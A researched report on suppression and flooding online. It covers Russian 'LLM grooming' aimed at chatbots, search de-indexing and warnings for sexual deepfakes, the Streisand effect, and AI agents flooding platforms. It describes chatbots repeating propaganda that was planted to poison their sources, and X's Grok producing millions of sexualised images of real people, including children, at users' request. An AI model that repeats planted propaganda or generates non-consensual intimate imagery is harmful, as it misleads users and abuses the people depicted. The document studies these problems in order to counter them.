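In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, accused a pro-Russian network called Pravda of deliberately exploiting data voids. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that its main targets were AI models, not human readers. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

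NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of responses, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no answer in 18.22 percent, according to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Seven of the ten cited Pravda pages as sources.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They asked each of four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used Pravda links to support a false claim.

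Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, so outsiders would need to see the answers to judge the last complaint. The two tests also differed in scope, as NewsGuard included six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues did not test, and only five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report.

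The chatbots cited Pravda only when answering questions about obscure details, which is evidence for data voids. Ten of the 13 questions were of this kind, covering, for example, specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The 320 answers to them contained all 34 citations. The other three questions concerned false claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Three questions is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that good coverage keeps Pravda out of chatbots' answers.

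Data voids don't rule out grooming, however. A propagandist who wanted chatbots to cite his sites would have good reason to write about topics that nobody else covers. Riddle argues that the two audits are compatible largely for this reason, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void on purpose. Their results are better evidence about when chatbots cite Pravda pages than about why the network publishes them.

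Their account also doesn't explain some of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or repeated the claim in the question. Alyukov and colleagues report that each chatbot automatically determined whether to search the web, which makes these possibilities hard to separate.

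To test whether data voids lead chatbots to repeat false claims, researchers could pick 100 obscure false claims, publish a well-sourced correction for a random half, and question the chatbots before and after. If voids are the cause, answers about the corrected claims should improve as soon as search engines list the new pages. Chatbots might keep repeating claims they learned in training for longer.

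In October 2025, the think tank ISD reported on how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, written in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. This figure is not comparable with NewsGuard's 33 percent, because an answer can cite such an outlet without repeating a falsehood, for instance when it reports what the Russian government has said.

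Euronews (2026) reported in July on a test by Demos, a British think tank, of whether AI models cite Russian propaganda. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers. Mistral objected that its raw models differ from its finished product, which has built-in checks on context. These are fair objections to using the test as a guide to what the public sees. The companies could provide a better guide by releasing figures on how often their current products cite Russian propaganda.

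Some developers already take precautions against grooming. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed the Pravda network's sites from its training data. This takes little effort, so it is reasonable even if grooming turns out to be rare. But a chatbot built on the model could still find Pravda's pages if it searched the web.

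## Blocking, demoting and de-indexing search results

Publishing good pages can push a bad one down the search results, but the search engine company can act on the bad page directly. Digitalt Ansvar's *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* (2025), a report by a Danish campaign group, explains search in three steps. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page, the search engine stores a copy of each page in its index, and a ranking program orders the matching copies when somebody types a query.

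De-indexing deletes a search engine's stored copy of a page, while demotion ranks the page lower in the results. A query block stops the search engine from returning any results, and a warning only adds a message for the searcher.

| Measure | Who decides | What the searcher sees | What people can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a query | The search company | An error message or an empty page | Everything, through feeds, links and other search terms |
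| Ranking a page lower | The company, through its ranking program | Ordinary results, with the page further down | Everything, by scrolling or searching more precisely |
| De-indexing a page | The company, often after a request from the person shown or a copyright owner | Ordinary results without the page | The page itself, through links and other search engines |
| Showing a warning | The company, often using a program that guesses what the searcher wants | A message above the results | Everything |

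### X's block on Taylor Swift's name

During X's block in January 2024, a search for Swift's name produced an error message that invited the user to try again and added, "Don't fret — it's not your fault." The message reads like a technical fault, but X told the press in a statement that it was acting out of caution, according to Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024).

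The block was also easy to get around, because a search with the name in quotation marks still returned posts. It probably stopped casual searchers more often than determined ones.

Blocking searches for Swift's name that weekend hid messages of support, fans' #ProtectTaylorSwift posts and news about the images from people who weren't looking for the fakes. The best argument for the block is that it kept some of these people from coming across a fake by accident. It also worked without X having to find every image, and the detection company Reality Defender had counted at least a couple of dozen different ones. Blocking only narrower phrases, such as "Taylor Swift AI", would have done less damage, though it would still have hidden some news reports.

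Blocks make more sense for queries that hardly anyone has a good reason to type. According to Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways*, a search engine for the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers can't open) blocked more than 3 million searches for child sexual abuse material in 140 days of 2025, about 16 percent of all its searches. The count doesn't measure how many people stopped searching, because someone who rewords a blocked query five times adds five to the total.

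### Warnings that try to deter the searcher

A search engine can also leave the results in place and show a warning. Google's data-void banners were about the quality of the results, whereas deterrence messages are meant to discourage people from searching. Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, examine the use of deterrence messages in searches for NCII. They argue that researchers have neglected search, although it can lead people to share or create these images, or to see them as normal.

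The closest large-scale evidence concerns searches for child sexual abuse material. Google has shown a message above the results of these searches since 2013, and for most of that time the message was mainly about where to report illegal content. On 12 February 2025, Google switched 11 countries and regions to a new version about the consequences of searching for this material and where to get help to stop.

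Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, used Google's logs to measure the effect, subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in behaviour after the switch. The new message reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. People clicked on a link to a source of help 0.73 percent of the time. The old message had been appearing on about 20 million queries a month, so the same click rate at that volume would mean roughly 146,000 clicks a month.

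The study compares two warnings, so it doesn't show how much better either is than no warning. It also can't show whether people resumed searching the next day or on another search engine. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google.

Randomised experiments offer some support. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images*, tested whether warnings would discourage men from visiting a fake website that offered free pornography. Umbach and colleagues reviewed a series of experiments led by Prichard and report that both threatening and therapeutic messages deterred some men. The samples were modest, and for ethical reasons the sites advertised "barely legal" pornography instead of abuse material.

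Warnings may work less well for NCII involving adults. Someone who searches for an actress's name and "nude" may be looking for a film scene she agreed to, and in many places looking at a deepfake of an adult is not a crime. Some searchers are victims checking what is online, and it would be cruel to accuse them of wrongdoing. Starting the message with a link to the removal form could help them. A search company could test whether such warnings work by showing them on a random half of these searches and comparing how many people in each half went on to open an explicit result.

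### Google's removals and demotions

Anyone shown in a sexual image without their consent can ask Google to remove it from its search results. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) describes a new form that lets people report several images at once and follow their requests online. They can also choose to have Google filter explicit results from similar searches in future.

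When Google grants a request, it removes the reported address from its results and looks for duplicates of the image. A person can opt out of the duplicate check, for example if she wants people to find the picture on her own blog. Google warns that the page may still be online and appear in other search engines. Since September 2025, Google has also been working with StopNCII, which lets victims share fingerprints of their images, according to *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* (Hunt, 2025).

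For AI fakes, the filter on similar searches may be the most useful of these protections. A newly generated image has no known fingerprint, but strangers searching for the woman can usually find it only if her name is on the page. A filter for explicit results under her name could therefore catch the image even if it is new.

Google also demotes fakes without waiting for the victim to ask. When someone searches for sexual fakes of a named person, it tries to show other material, such as news articles. It also lowers the ranking of whole sites that have had many fakes removed from its results, so one woman's successful request can make fakes of other women harder to find. According to Google documentation quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes*, the company looks for the same pattern on other sites and demotes those too.

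Higham (2024) reported in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that the year's changes had cut exposure to explicit images on searches for fakes of named people by more than 70 percent. Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure since that July 2024 announcement, in which it didn't explain how it measured exposure or how many searches the figure covered. The 70 percent is also an average, and the reduction may vary widely from person to person because Google can show better pages only when they exist. A search for a student's deepfakes may have no news articles to show, whereas there are thousands about Swift's.

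In an outside check, Digitalt Ansvar searched for a common English term for sexual deepfakes on 1 February 2024 and again on 10 October 2025, and counted how many of the first 100 results advertised such material or tools for making it.

| Search engine | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26 | 33 |
| Bing | 92 | 0 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 | 0 |

Google's count rose, but the results appeared much further down the list, so fewer people probably saw them. Digitalt Ansvar concludes that search engines should de-index sites devoted to this material. The zeros for Bing and DuckDuckGo seem to support that, but the test would also have recorded a zero if the pages ranked below the top 100, so those engines may only have demoted them more aggressively. The test also used only one search term, and the Applied Social Media Lab cites a 2025 study in which searches for three other terms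 on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to tools for making NCII.

De-indexing could cut the traffic to these sites substantially. Digitalt Ansvar cites estimates that search engines supplied between 43 and 83 percent of visits to the sites it found in September 2025. Even de-indexing a site from every search engine would reduce its visits by less than its search share, because some of those visitors searched for the site by name and could go there directly instead.

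### How long de-indexing takes

The best figures on delays come from copyright notices. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 54,000 notices about NCII, dating from 2012 to 2024, from the public archive Lumen. The notices covered over 85 million web addresses. To measure delays, the researchers checked a smaller set of 70,502 addresses every day in August and September 2024 to see whether each page still loaded and whether Google still listed it.

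| Time since the notice | Pages gone from the host | Pages gone from Google's index |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4% | 10% |
| 61 days | 47% | almost 100% |

The median time to de-index was 11.7 days according to the paper's abstract, or 11.37 according to its results section. Either is far too slow for an image that spreads within hours. But Google eventually dropped nearly all the pages from its results, even though more than half were still online when the study ended.

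Hosts that were slow to remove content may not have ignored complaints, because these notices went to Google and the researchers had no record of whether the senders had also contacted the smaller sites. Of the 13 domains that stood out in complaints about private images, 12 were too small to rank among the country's 2,500 busiest, yet they drew between 1.6 million and 55 million visitors a month. When a host won't cooperate, de-indexing may be a victim's only remedy.

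The median is also a poor guide to how long a private victim waits, because about 95 percent of the addresses came from commercial notices, mostly sent on behalf of performers whose paid content had leaked. Google de-indexed only 31 percent of those addresses within a week. For private images, it de-indexed 58 percent within three days and 87 percent within a week, so the median for that group was at most three days. It is unclear how many people that group represents. Qiwei and colleagues report 50 private notices, but their overall total implies 500. The lower number seems too low, because the researchers followed at most 50 addresses per notice and this group has 3,483 addresses.

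None of this shows how quickly Google handles a sexual deepfake today. The data predate the new form, and copyright law rarely helps the person shown in a deepfake. Google could settle this question by publishing its median response time for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requests.

Qiwei and colleagues suggest hiding reported material while somebody reviews the claim. This would work well for search engines because they can restore a result as easily as they hide it, and the page stays online throughout.

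### Results that outlast the page

Search engines can also keep listing an image after it has disappeared from its host. The Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation looked for such listings in *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit of the European Parliament (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). Between 26 and 30 September 2026, the researchers searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women.

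| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery still online | 8 |
| A page about the member with a link to an AI tool for making fakes | 22 |
| A working page, source material or a request for fakes under the member's name | 11 |
| A search record whose content the researchers could not find | 37 |
| A search record from a domain that authorities had taken down | 26 |

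Many members fall into more than one group. The last two groups contain 46 different people, so 17 members must be in both. Nearly six times as many members had leftover records as had fakes online.

A leftover record doesn't prove that a fake ever existed, so that comparison needs care. Some sites use politicians' names just to attract searches, and a politician can share a name with an adult performer. In the think tank's earlier audit of national parliaments, Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. At that rate, 720 names would produce about 50 chance matches, so the results depend on the researchers spotting and discarding them.

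Ordinary searchers probably also see few of these records. The researchers used a Google service that let them search 20 chosen sites at a time. In an ordinary search, the same record competes with everything else on the web about a well-known politician. In the earlier audit, a normal Google search returned none of the 47 records from the domain seized in June, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026).

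Even so, the records last a long time. US authorities announced the June seizure on the 12th, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), and records from that domain still came up for ten members at least 106 days later. The copyright study checked Google's index with the same kind of tool and found that nearly every reported page had gone within 61 days. Google seems to clear missing pages much faster on request than when it has to detect their removal on its own.

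A leftover search result can harm someone without showing the image. It usually has a title and a line or two of text, so an employer may read a woman's name next to the words "sex tape". If the link no longer works, the employer can't see that the video was an obvious fake and may assume it was real. Much of the remaining damage therefore comes from false belief, as with disinformation, and an accurate page about the fake could undo some of it. But she would still be reminded of the abuse whenever she searched for herself. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports that the think tank sees risks to both reputation and mental health.

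### Should search engines drop seized domains automatically?

Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result from a domain once authorities have seized it. They note that the right to erasure under EU data-protection law currently works one web address and one person at a time. Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 domains with roughly 1,200 people on them. A search engine would need only the domain names to apply an automatic rule, but without one, each of those people may have to find and report the remaining search results herself.

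A rule for seized domains would bring a modest benefit. It would not help the eight members whose fakes were still online, or stop an operator who reopened at a new address. But it would take little effort, and it would spare victims work that they should not have to do.

One objection to de-indexing seized domains is that authorities make mistakes. They can seize a domain before anyone has been convicted, and a domain may contain lawful pages or belong to many unrelated users. De-indexing does little extra damage during the seizure, because visitors can't open the pages anyway, but it does harm if a court returns the domain and its pages stay missing from search. De-indexing should therefore end when the seizure does, and the search engine should promptly crawl the site again.

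Secrecy is harder to deal with, since searchers can't tell that a result is missing. Outsiders know how long Google takes to process copyright notices only because it sends the notices to Lumen. An automatic system should leave a similar record of the domain, date and authority responsible. Digitalt Ansvar keeps its list of abuse sites private because a public list of working sites would advertise them. A list of seized domains, however, would send visitors only to a law-enforcement notice.

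De-indexing could also hide material the public needs. News reports and court documents about a seized site would stay in search results if the rule covered only pages on that site's domain. But researchers would lose a way to count the people affected, and some victims might never learn they had been on the site. Search companies could keep the old records for a fixed period and release them to victims, courts and approved researchers.

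The case for automatic removal is much weaker when the seized domain belongs to a news site. Old search results may be among the few public traces of what the site published, and a government that seized the domain of a newspaper critical of it could also erase the paper from search. Lawmakers should therefore limit any automatic rule to seizures over NCII and similar abuse.

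## Whether suppression draws attention to what it hides

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. A lawsuit or public ban reveals that there is something to look for, while a search engine can drop a page without anyone noticing.

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman and an online photo seller for $50 million over a picture that showed her house in Malibu, California. The picture was in a public archive of thousands of photographs of the state's coastline. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that people had downloaded it six times before the lawsuit, and that two of those downloads were by Streisand's lawyers. Publicity about the lawsuit brought more than 420,000 downloads within a month. A court dismissed the case that December.

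According to Webworm's *20 Years of The Streisand Effect*, Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, coined the name a couple of years later. A resort had sent a legal threat to a website that collected photographs of urinals, which reminded him of Streisand.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Lists of Streisand effects include only failed attempts at suppression. Jansen and Martin point out that these lists have no control group. Schools and employers routinely ban things without backlash, and no list can include the most successful cover-ups, because nobody knows about them.

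Cases where suppression partly succeeded are easier to study. In 1996 the investigator Nicky Hager published a book about Echelon, a secret spying system run by the United States and four allies. The book reached a small audience already worried about surveillance, and most of the public knew nothing of such programs until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

The number of routine removals also suggests that backfires are rare. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025), an article about the European court ruling on the "right to be forgotten", gives an older figure of 6 to 8 million copyright removal requests a week to Google, which granted most of them. If one in a million had backfired as Streisand's lawsuit did, there would have been six to eight such cases every week.

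Rare backfires can still matter because they can add far more views than a successful removal prevents. Suppose a removal normally prevents 1,000 views but adds 420,000 if it backfires. It reduces exposure on average only if the chance of a backfire is below about 1 in 420. The chance is probably well below that for an ordinary report to a platform, but it may not be for a celebrity's $50 million lawsuit.

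### The conditions for a backfire

Jansen and Martin say censorship backfires when censors fail to contain outrage. Censors try to contain it by hiding what they are doing, belittling the target, playing down the consequences, going through official channels and intimidating people. Streisand could not hide her lawsuit once the press had noticed it, and the size of her demand made people angrier.

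An earlier chapter, *Theory and backfire*, says that a backfire requires people to see an injustice and news of it to reach a receptive audience. For views of the material to rise, people must also still be able to find it. Suppression is therefore most likely to backfire when people learn of it, resent it and can find a copy.

In 2009, the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an injunction that barred The Guardian from reporting a question in Parliament about the dumping of toxic waste, or even saying that the injunction existed. The newspaper told readers that a court order prevented it from reporting a parliamentary question. Twitter users found the question overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday the next day.

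Curiosity, as well as resentment, can lead people to look. According to *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, censorship is interesting in itself, and people may take it as a sign that the hidden information is worth knowing. This matters for sexual fakes because someone can fully approve of a removal and still be curious about the picture.

### China's block on Instagram

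On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) studied how people reacted, using 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with mainland locations from that September and October. After the block, anyone posting from the mainland needed a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar tool, which connects through a computer abroad.

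The number of people posting in the sample fell from an average of 6,368 a day to 3,376, or 53 percent of the earlier level. The block reduced Instagram use, and Hobbs and Roberts say that it did not cause a Streisand effect.

But the block had what Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. People who downloaded a VPN app to get around it could also open sites that China had blocked for years. One such app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China, and new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 percent that day. By the next day, views were rising for blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the list of banned websites.

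The timing suggests that the block on Instagram, rather than the Hong Kong protests, drew people to Twitter. Mainland use of Twitter hardly changed during the first two days of protest, and there was no matching jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available. Most of the first accounts that the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, so few of the newcomers seem to have come for political news.

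The total number of people who got around the block is much less certain. The estimate of 8 to 16 million depends on a guess at how many Instagram users China had, and that guess comes from a survey about Facebook.

Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects when censorship is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and people run little risk of punishment. Removing a single image doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody looks at the same fake every day. Closing a whole forum fits better, since regulars who look for a replacement may find one with worse material.

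### Free access for students in Beijing

Even when people can easily reach hidden material, they may not seek it out. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and followed them for 18 months. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get past censorship and gave about two-thirds of the other 1,476, chosen at random, free use of a fast, reliable tool.

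Some of these students were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news, first through newsletters about blocked news sites and then through four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

| Group | Students | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Free access only | 313 | 55 percent activated the tool, and fewer than 5 percent of its active users regularly visited foreign news sites |
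| Free access and encouragement | 650 | About 69 percent activated the tool, and those who did spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site while the quizzes ran |

Missing the message doesn't seem to fully explain why students ignored the tool. When Chen and Yang sent some students a free video-streaming subscription in the same way, 86 percent activated it within a week. The newsletters alone had little effect on reading, but students who had taken the quizzes kept visiting the New York Times site after the payments stopped.

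After China blocked The Economist's website in April 2016 over its coverage of the country's leaders, students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the site. This looks like a small Streisand effect, but the coverage itself may have attracted the students.

The experiment suggests that most people won't look for a removed news story just because they can. It is much less reassuring about sexual images, because students who had no interest in blocked news were evidently interested in other blocked material. About 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the tool to look at pornography at least once. These figures presumably cover only students who had activated it, since Chen and Yang could not see anyone else's browsing.

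### Arrests in Saudi Arabia

Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied imprisonment, a far harsher kind of suppression. They identified 36 well-known Saudis with active Twitter accounts whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and early 2017 in connection with their posts. They analysed more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches for the prisoners' names.

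Prison did silence many of the people arrested. The 25 freed by the end of the study tweeted less than before their arrests. On a scale from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive), their average tweet about the regime went from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year the average became negative again, but less negative than before the arrests.

The arrests also drew attention to the people arrested. Searches in Saudi Arabia for their names jumped immediately afterwards but soon returned to normal. The jump was too short to show up in Pan and Siegel's comparison of monthly averages, but a test for sudden changes detected it.

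Interest on Twitter lasted longer. Tweets by the former prisoners averaged 60 retweets in the year after release, up from 13 in the year before arrest, though Twitter's growth in the country may explain part of the increase. The former prisoners' followers became more critical of the government, but some of the measured differences could be due to chance. Similar activists and clerics who had not been arrested carried on much as before.

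Pan and Siegel's choice of cases made a backlash more likely to appear. They studied arrests that the press had widely reported, and they caution that hidden repression may not provoke the same reaction. They also found 13 other prisoners without active Twitter accounts, who may include some of the people the government silenced most completely.

### From state censorship to platform removals

None of these three studies is about removing a fake, and several steps in applying them to fakes are untested.

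People may react differently when they face no threat of punishment. A Saudi who searches for a jailed activist might worry about the police, while someone who searches for a celebrity's fake nude usually has little to fear. Curiosity could therefore affect searches more than it did in Saudi Arabia.

Resentment of suppression is probably weaker when the person depicted asks for it. *Exposing and opposing censorship* explains backfire as a reaction to powerful people who break widely accepted norms. When a woman asks a platform to delete a fake nude of her, most people would say the person who posted it broke the norm.

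It is also unclear how many extra searches lead to extra views. Someone who searches for a celebrity after hearing about a takedown may read only a news report, especially if the search engine ranks news above the fakes.

The studies also didn't randomly vary whether people knew about the suppression. A platform could do this safely by deleting every reported sexual image and replacing a random half with removal notices that don't name anyone. If notices attract attention, searches for the people shown in those images should rise more than searches for the people whose images were removed without a notice.

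### Evidence since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a study since 2025 that measures whether a takedown or legal threat over synthetic media raised searches or views. Some researchers have recently studied retracted scientific papers, but a retraction is more like a warning label than a takedown, because the paper usually stays online.

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that media coverage of retracted papers was associated with faster retraction but also with more citations afterwards. The study does not show that the coverage caused the citations, some of which may have criticized the papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a retraction can sometimes make a paper more visible, but that people have often lost interest by the time it comes. The same may be true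 when a platform removes a viral fake late.

*Streisand effect*, an encyclopedia article, reports a 12 percent rise in the library circulation of banned books in the United States. That is tiny beside the jump from six downloads to 420,000. If suppression usually increases attention by something closer to 12 percent, removing most copies of an image would still greatly reduce viewing.

Quiet suppression can work for a while even against a publisher that campaigns against censorship. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole*, somebody filed nine requests between 7 May and 23 June 2025 that repeatedly removed one of the foundation's articles from Google's results. The foundation eventually spotted the pattern and got the active requests cancelled, but the suppression had worked for weeks before it drew publicity.

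### Three kinds of removal

The conditions for backfire give different predictions for a private person, a celebrity and a political fake.

| What the platform removes | Do people hear about it? | Do they resent it? | Can they find copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake nude of a private woman, quietly | Usually only the poster and a few others | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Fake nudes of a celebrity, with publicity | Yes | Rarely, but many are curious | Often |
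| A political fake whose supporters allege censorship | Yes | Yes, among supporters | Usually |

For the private woman, the main danger is that somebody who wants to hurt her learns of the removal. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* quotes a warning that telling a publisher about a removal from search "could exacerbate an already difficult situation". Even if Google doesn't say who asked, the publisher can search for each name on the page and see which search no longer returns that page.

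Google's European sites have shown a notice on searches for people's names in general, saying that some results "may have been removed." Seeing the notice therefore doesn't reveal whether any results about a particular person were removed. Social media platforms could likewise publish total numbers of removals without marking individual ones.

González, the private citizen whose complaint led to the European ruling, wanted Google to stop linking his name to a 16-year-old notice about an auction of his property. His victory helped other people hide old information, but the publicity made his own auction widely known.

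A celebrity usually can't keep a removal quiet, but publicity may add little if the images have already been widely seen. The most-viewed Swift post had 45 million views before X announced any removals. Streisand's photograph was obscure, so nearly all of its audience came from the lawsuit. A celebrity who finds a fake with 200 views is in a similar position to Streisand and would do better to report it privately. She can still campaign for better laws later, without describing the image or saying where it appeared.

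Of the three cases, suppression is most likely to backfire with a political fake. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post article alleging corruption involving Joe Biden's son. The article was a news story and not a fake, but the comparison is useful. According to *Streisand effect*, shares rose from 5,500 to about 10,000 every 15 minutes soon after the block. Twitter reversed its decision the next day. The story was new and might have kept spreading anyway, but the block gave Biden's opponents a grievance, and anyone could still read the article on the newspaper's own site.

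Supporters of a removed political fake can also claim that the platform deleted it because it was true. People may even invent a political motive. When X blocked searches for Swift's name, a rumour spread that it was hiding her support for Biden. A platform can often avoid this by leaving the fake up with a prominent correction. If it has to remove the post, it should explain what is fake and how it knows.

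Publicity does less harm when the people it attracts find a convincing correction, but that is no help with an abusive image.

### When a hashtag advertises the images

Like a lawsuit, counter-flooding can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Someone who had never heard of the Swift fakes might see #ProtectTaylorSwift, wonder what she needed protecting from and search for the answer.

Saudi activists used this kind of attention to their advantage. After the authorities arrested Loujain al-Hathloul, who had tried to drive into the country despite its ban on women driving, the hashtag #FreeLoujain spread quickly, according to Pan and Siegel. Her supporters wanted as many people as possible to know about her case. Swift's fans were trying to do something much harder with a hashtag, which was to support her without sending anyone to the images.

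In the earlier example of 100,000 concert photos, the flood did more harm than good once the number of searchers grew to more than about six and a half times the original number. Suppose 20,000 people were already going to search for fakes of the singer, and the fans' hashtag reaches 5 million others who hadn't heard of them. The flood backfires if a little over 2 percent of those others search too.

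Nobody has measured how many people searched for the Swift images because of the hashtag. Many would have heard about the images anyway from news reports. The risk of drawing attention to a fake is greater when the victim is less famous, because supporters may be the first to tell a large audience that it exists.

Supporters can reduce the risk by leaving the abuse out of their posts. The tag cleaners who crowded out photographs of Bianca Devins's body did this by uploading pink grids and clouds. Fans could post concert photos with captions about the concert and organise the reporting in a private group.

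This would make the campaign less open and, in that respect, more like the work of China's paid posters. But secrecy matters much less when the flood is burying a fake nude rather than political speech.

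## What changes when AI agents can flood

The tag cleaners and Swift's fans posted by hand, so the size of a flood depended on how many people had time to post. AI agents loosen that limit because they can carry out multi-step tasks, such as running accounts and posting, with little human direction.

In 2017 the law professor Tim Wu argued that publishing had become easy and listeners' attention scarce. American free speech law took shape when few people could publish, and it protects speakers from government punishment. Somebody who wants to silence a critic can now drown them out instead of punishing them, which Wu calls flooding or "reverse censorship". That spring, somebody had used bots to send the US communications regulator comments under the stolen identities of more than 100,000 people.

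Those bots had an easier task than a fan posting concert photos, because the regulator had asked for comments and the bots didn't have to compete for its attention. Reports to a platform don't have to compete for attention either, since somebody has to review them.

### What agents make cheap

Agents reduce the cost of both abuse and the responses to it:

- **Variants of an image.** From one ordinary photo, an agent can produce hundreds of fakes, and hash matching against the first won't find the others.
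- **Accounts.** Agents can open accounts, fill in the profiles and keep them active.
- **Replies.** Every reply can be different, so a filter that looks for duplicates will miss them.
- **Reports.** A thousand complaints about one lawful post can each have their own wording.
- **Appeals.** Someone whose abusive posts come down can contest every removal at almost no cost.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that "agentic inference capacity", roughly the amount of agent work that the world's AI chips can do, grew 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Nearly all of that capacity goes to ordinary uses, but a flood needs very little of it. A hundred thousand 20-word captions total 2 million words, a small job for a current model. Working accounts and a place in people's feeds are probably much harder to get than computing power.

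### Grok and the three million images

Grok, X's chatbot, gained an image-editing feature in December 2025. Users could ask Grok in a public reply to change somebody's picture, and it would post the result in the same thread.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute and reports that an estimated 23,000 of the images were of children.

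With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The New York Times (2026) made its own conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41 percent of posts, but counted only images of women over nine days. Both figures may include images of invented people or of users who asked for pictures of themselves, so neither is a count of NCII.

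On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes, although Engadget reported that the separate Grok app apparently still allowed this. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by then, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. Several countries banned Grok, according to an Agence France-Presse story carried by SpaceDaily.

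The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely NCII, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

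The two studies' figures, 65 percent and 3 percent, measure different things, so they don't show a fall. The CCDH counted all sexualised images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether the restrictions reduced abuse.

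The later study does show that a few people did much of the damage. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended every user after their first case, and none had returned under another name, there would have been 45 percent fewer cases.

When one system both generates and posts media, nobody has time to intervene between the two steps, but one company controls both. X could check each picture before Grok posts it, as Fontana and colleagues recommend, so that any fake it caught would get no views. No platform can do this when someone makes the image with a downloaded model on their own computer.

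### Simulated floods

Grok posted where people were already looking. An agent with a new account has no followers, and nobody may notice how much it posts.

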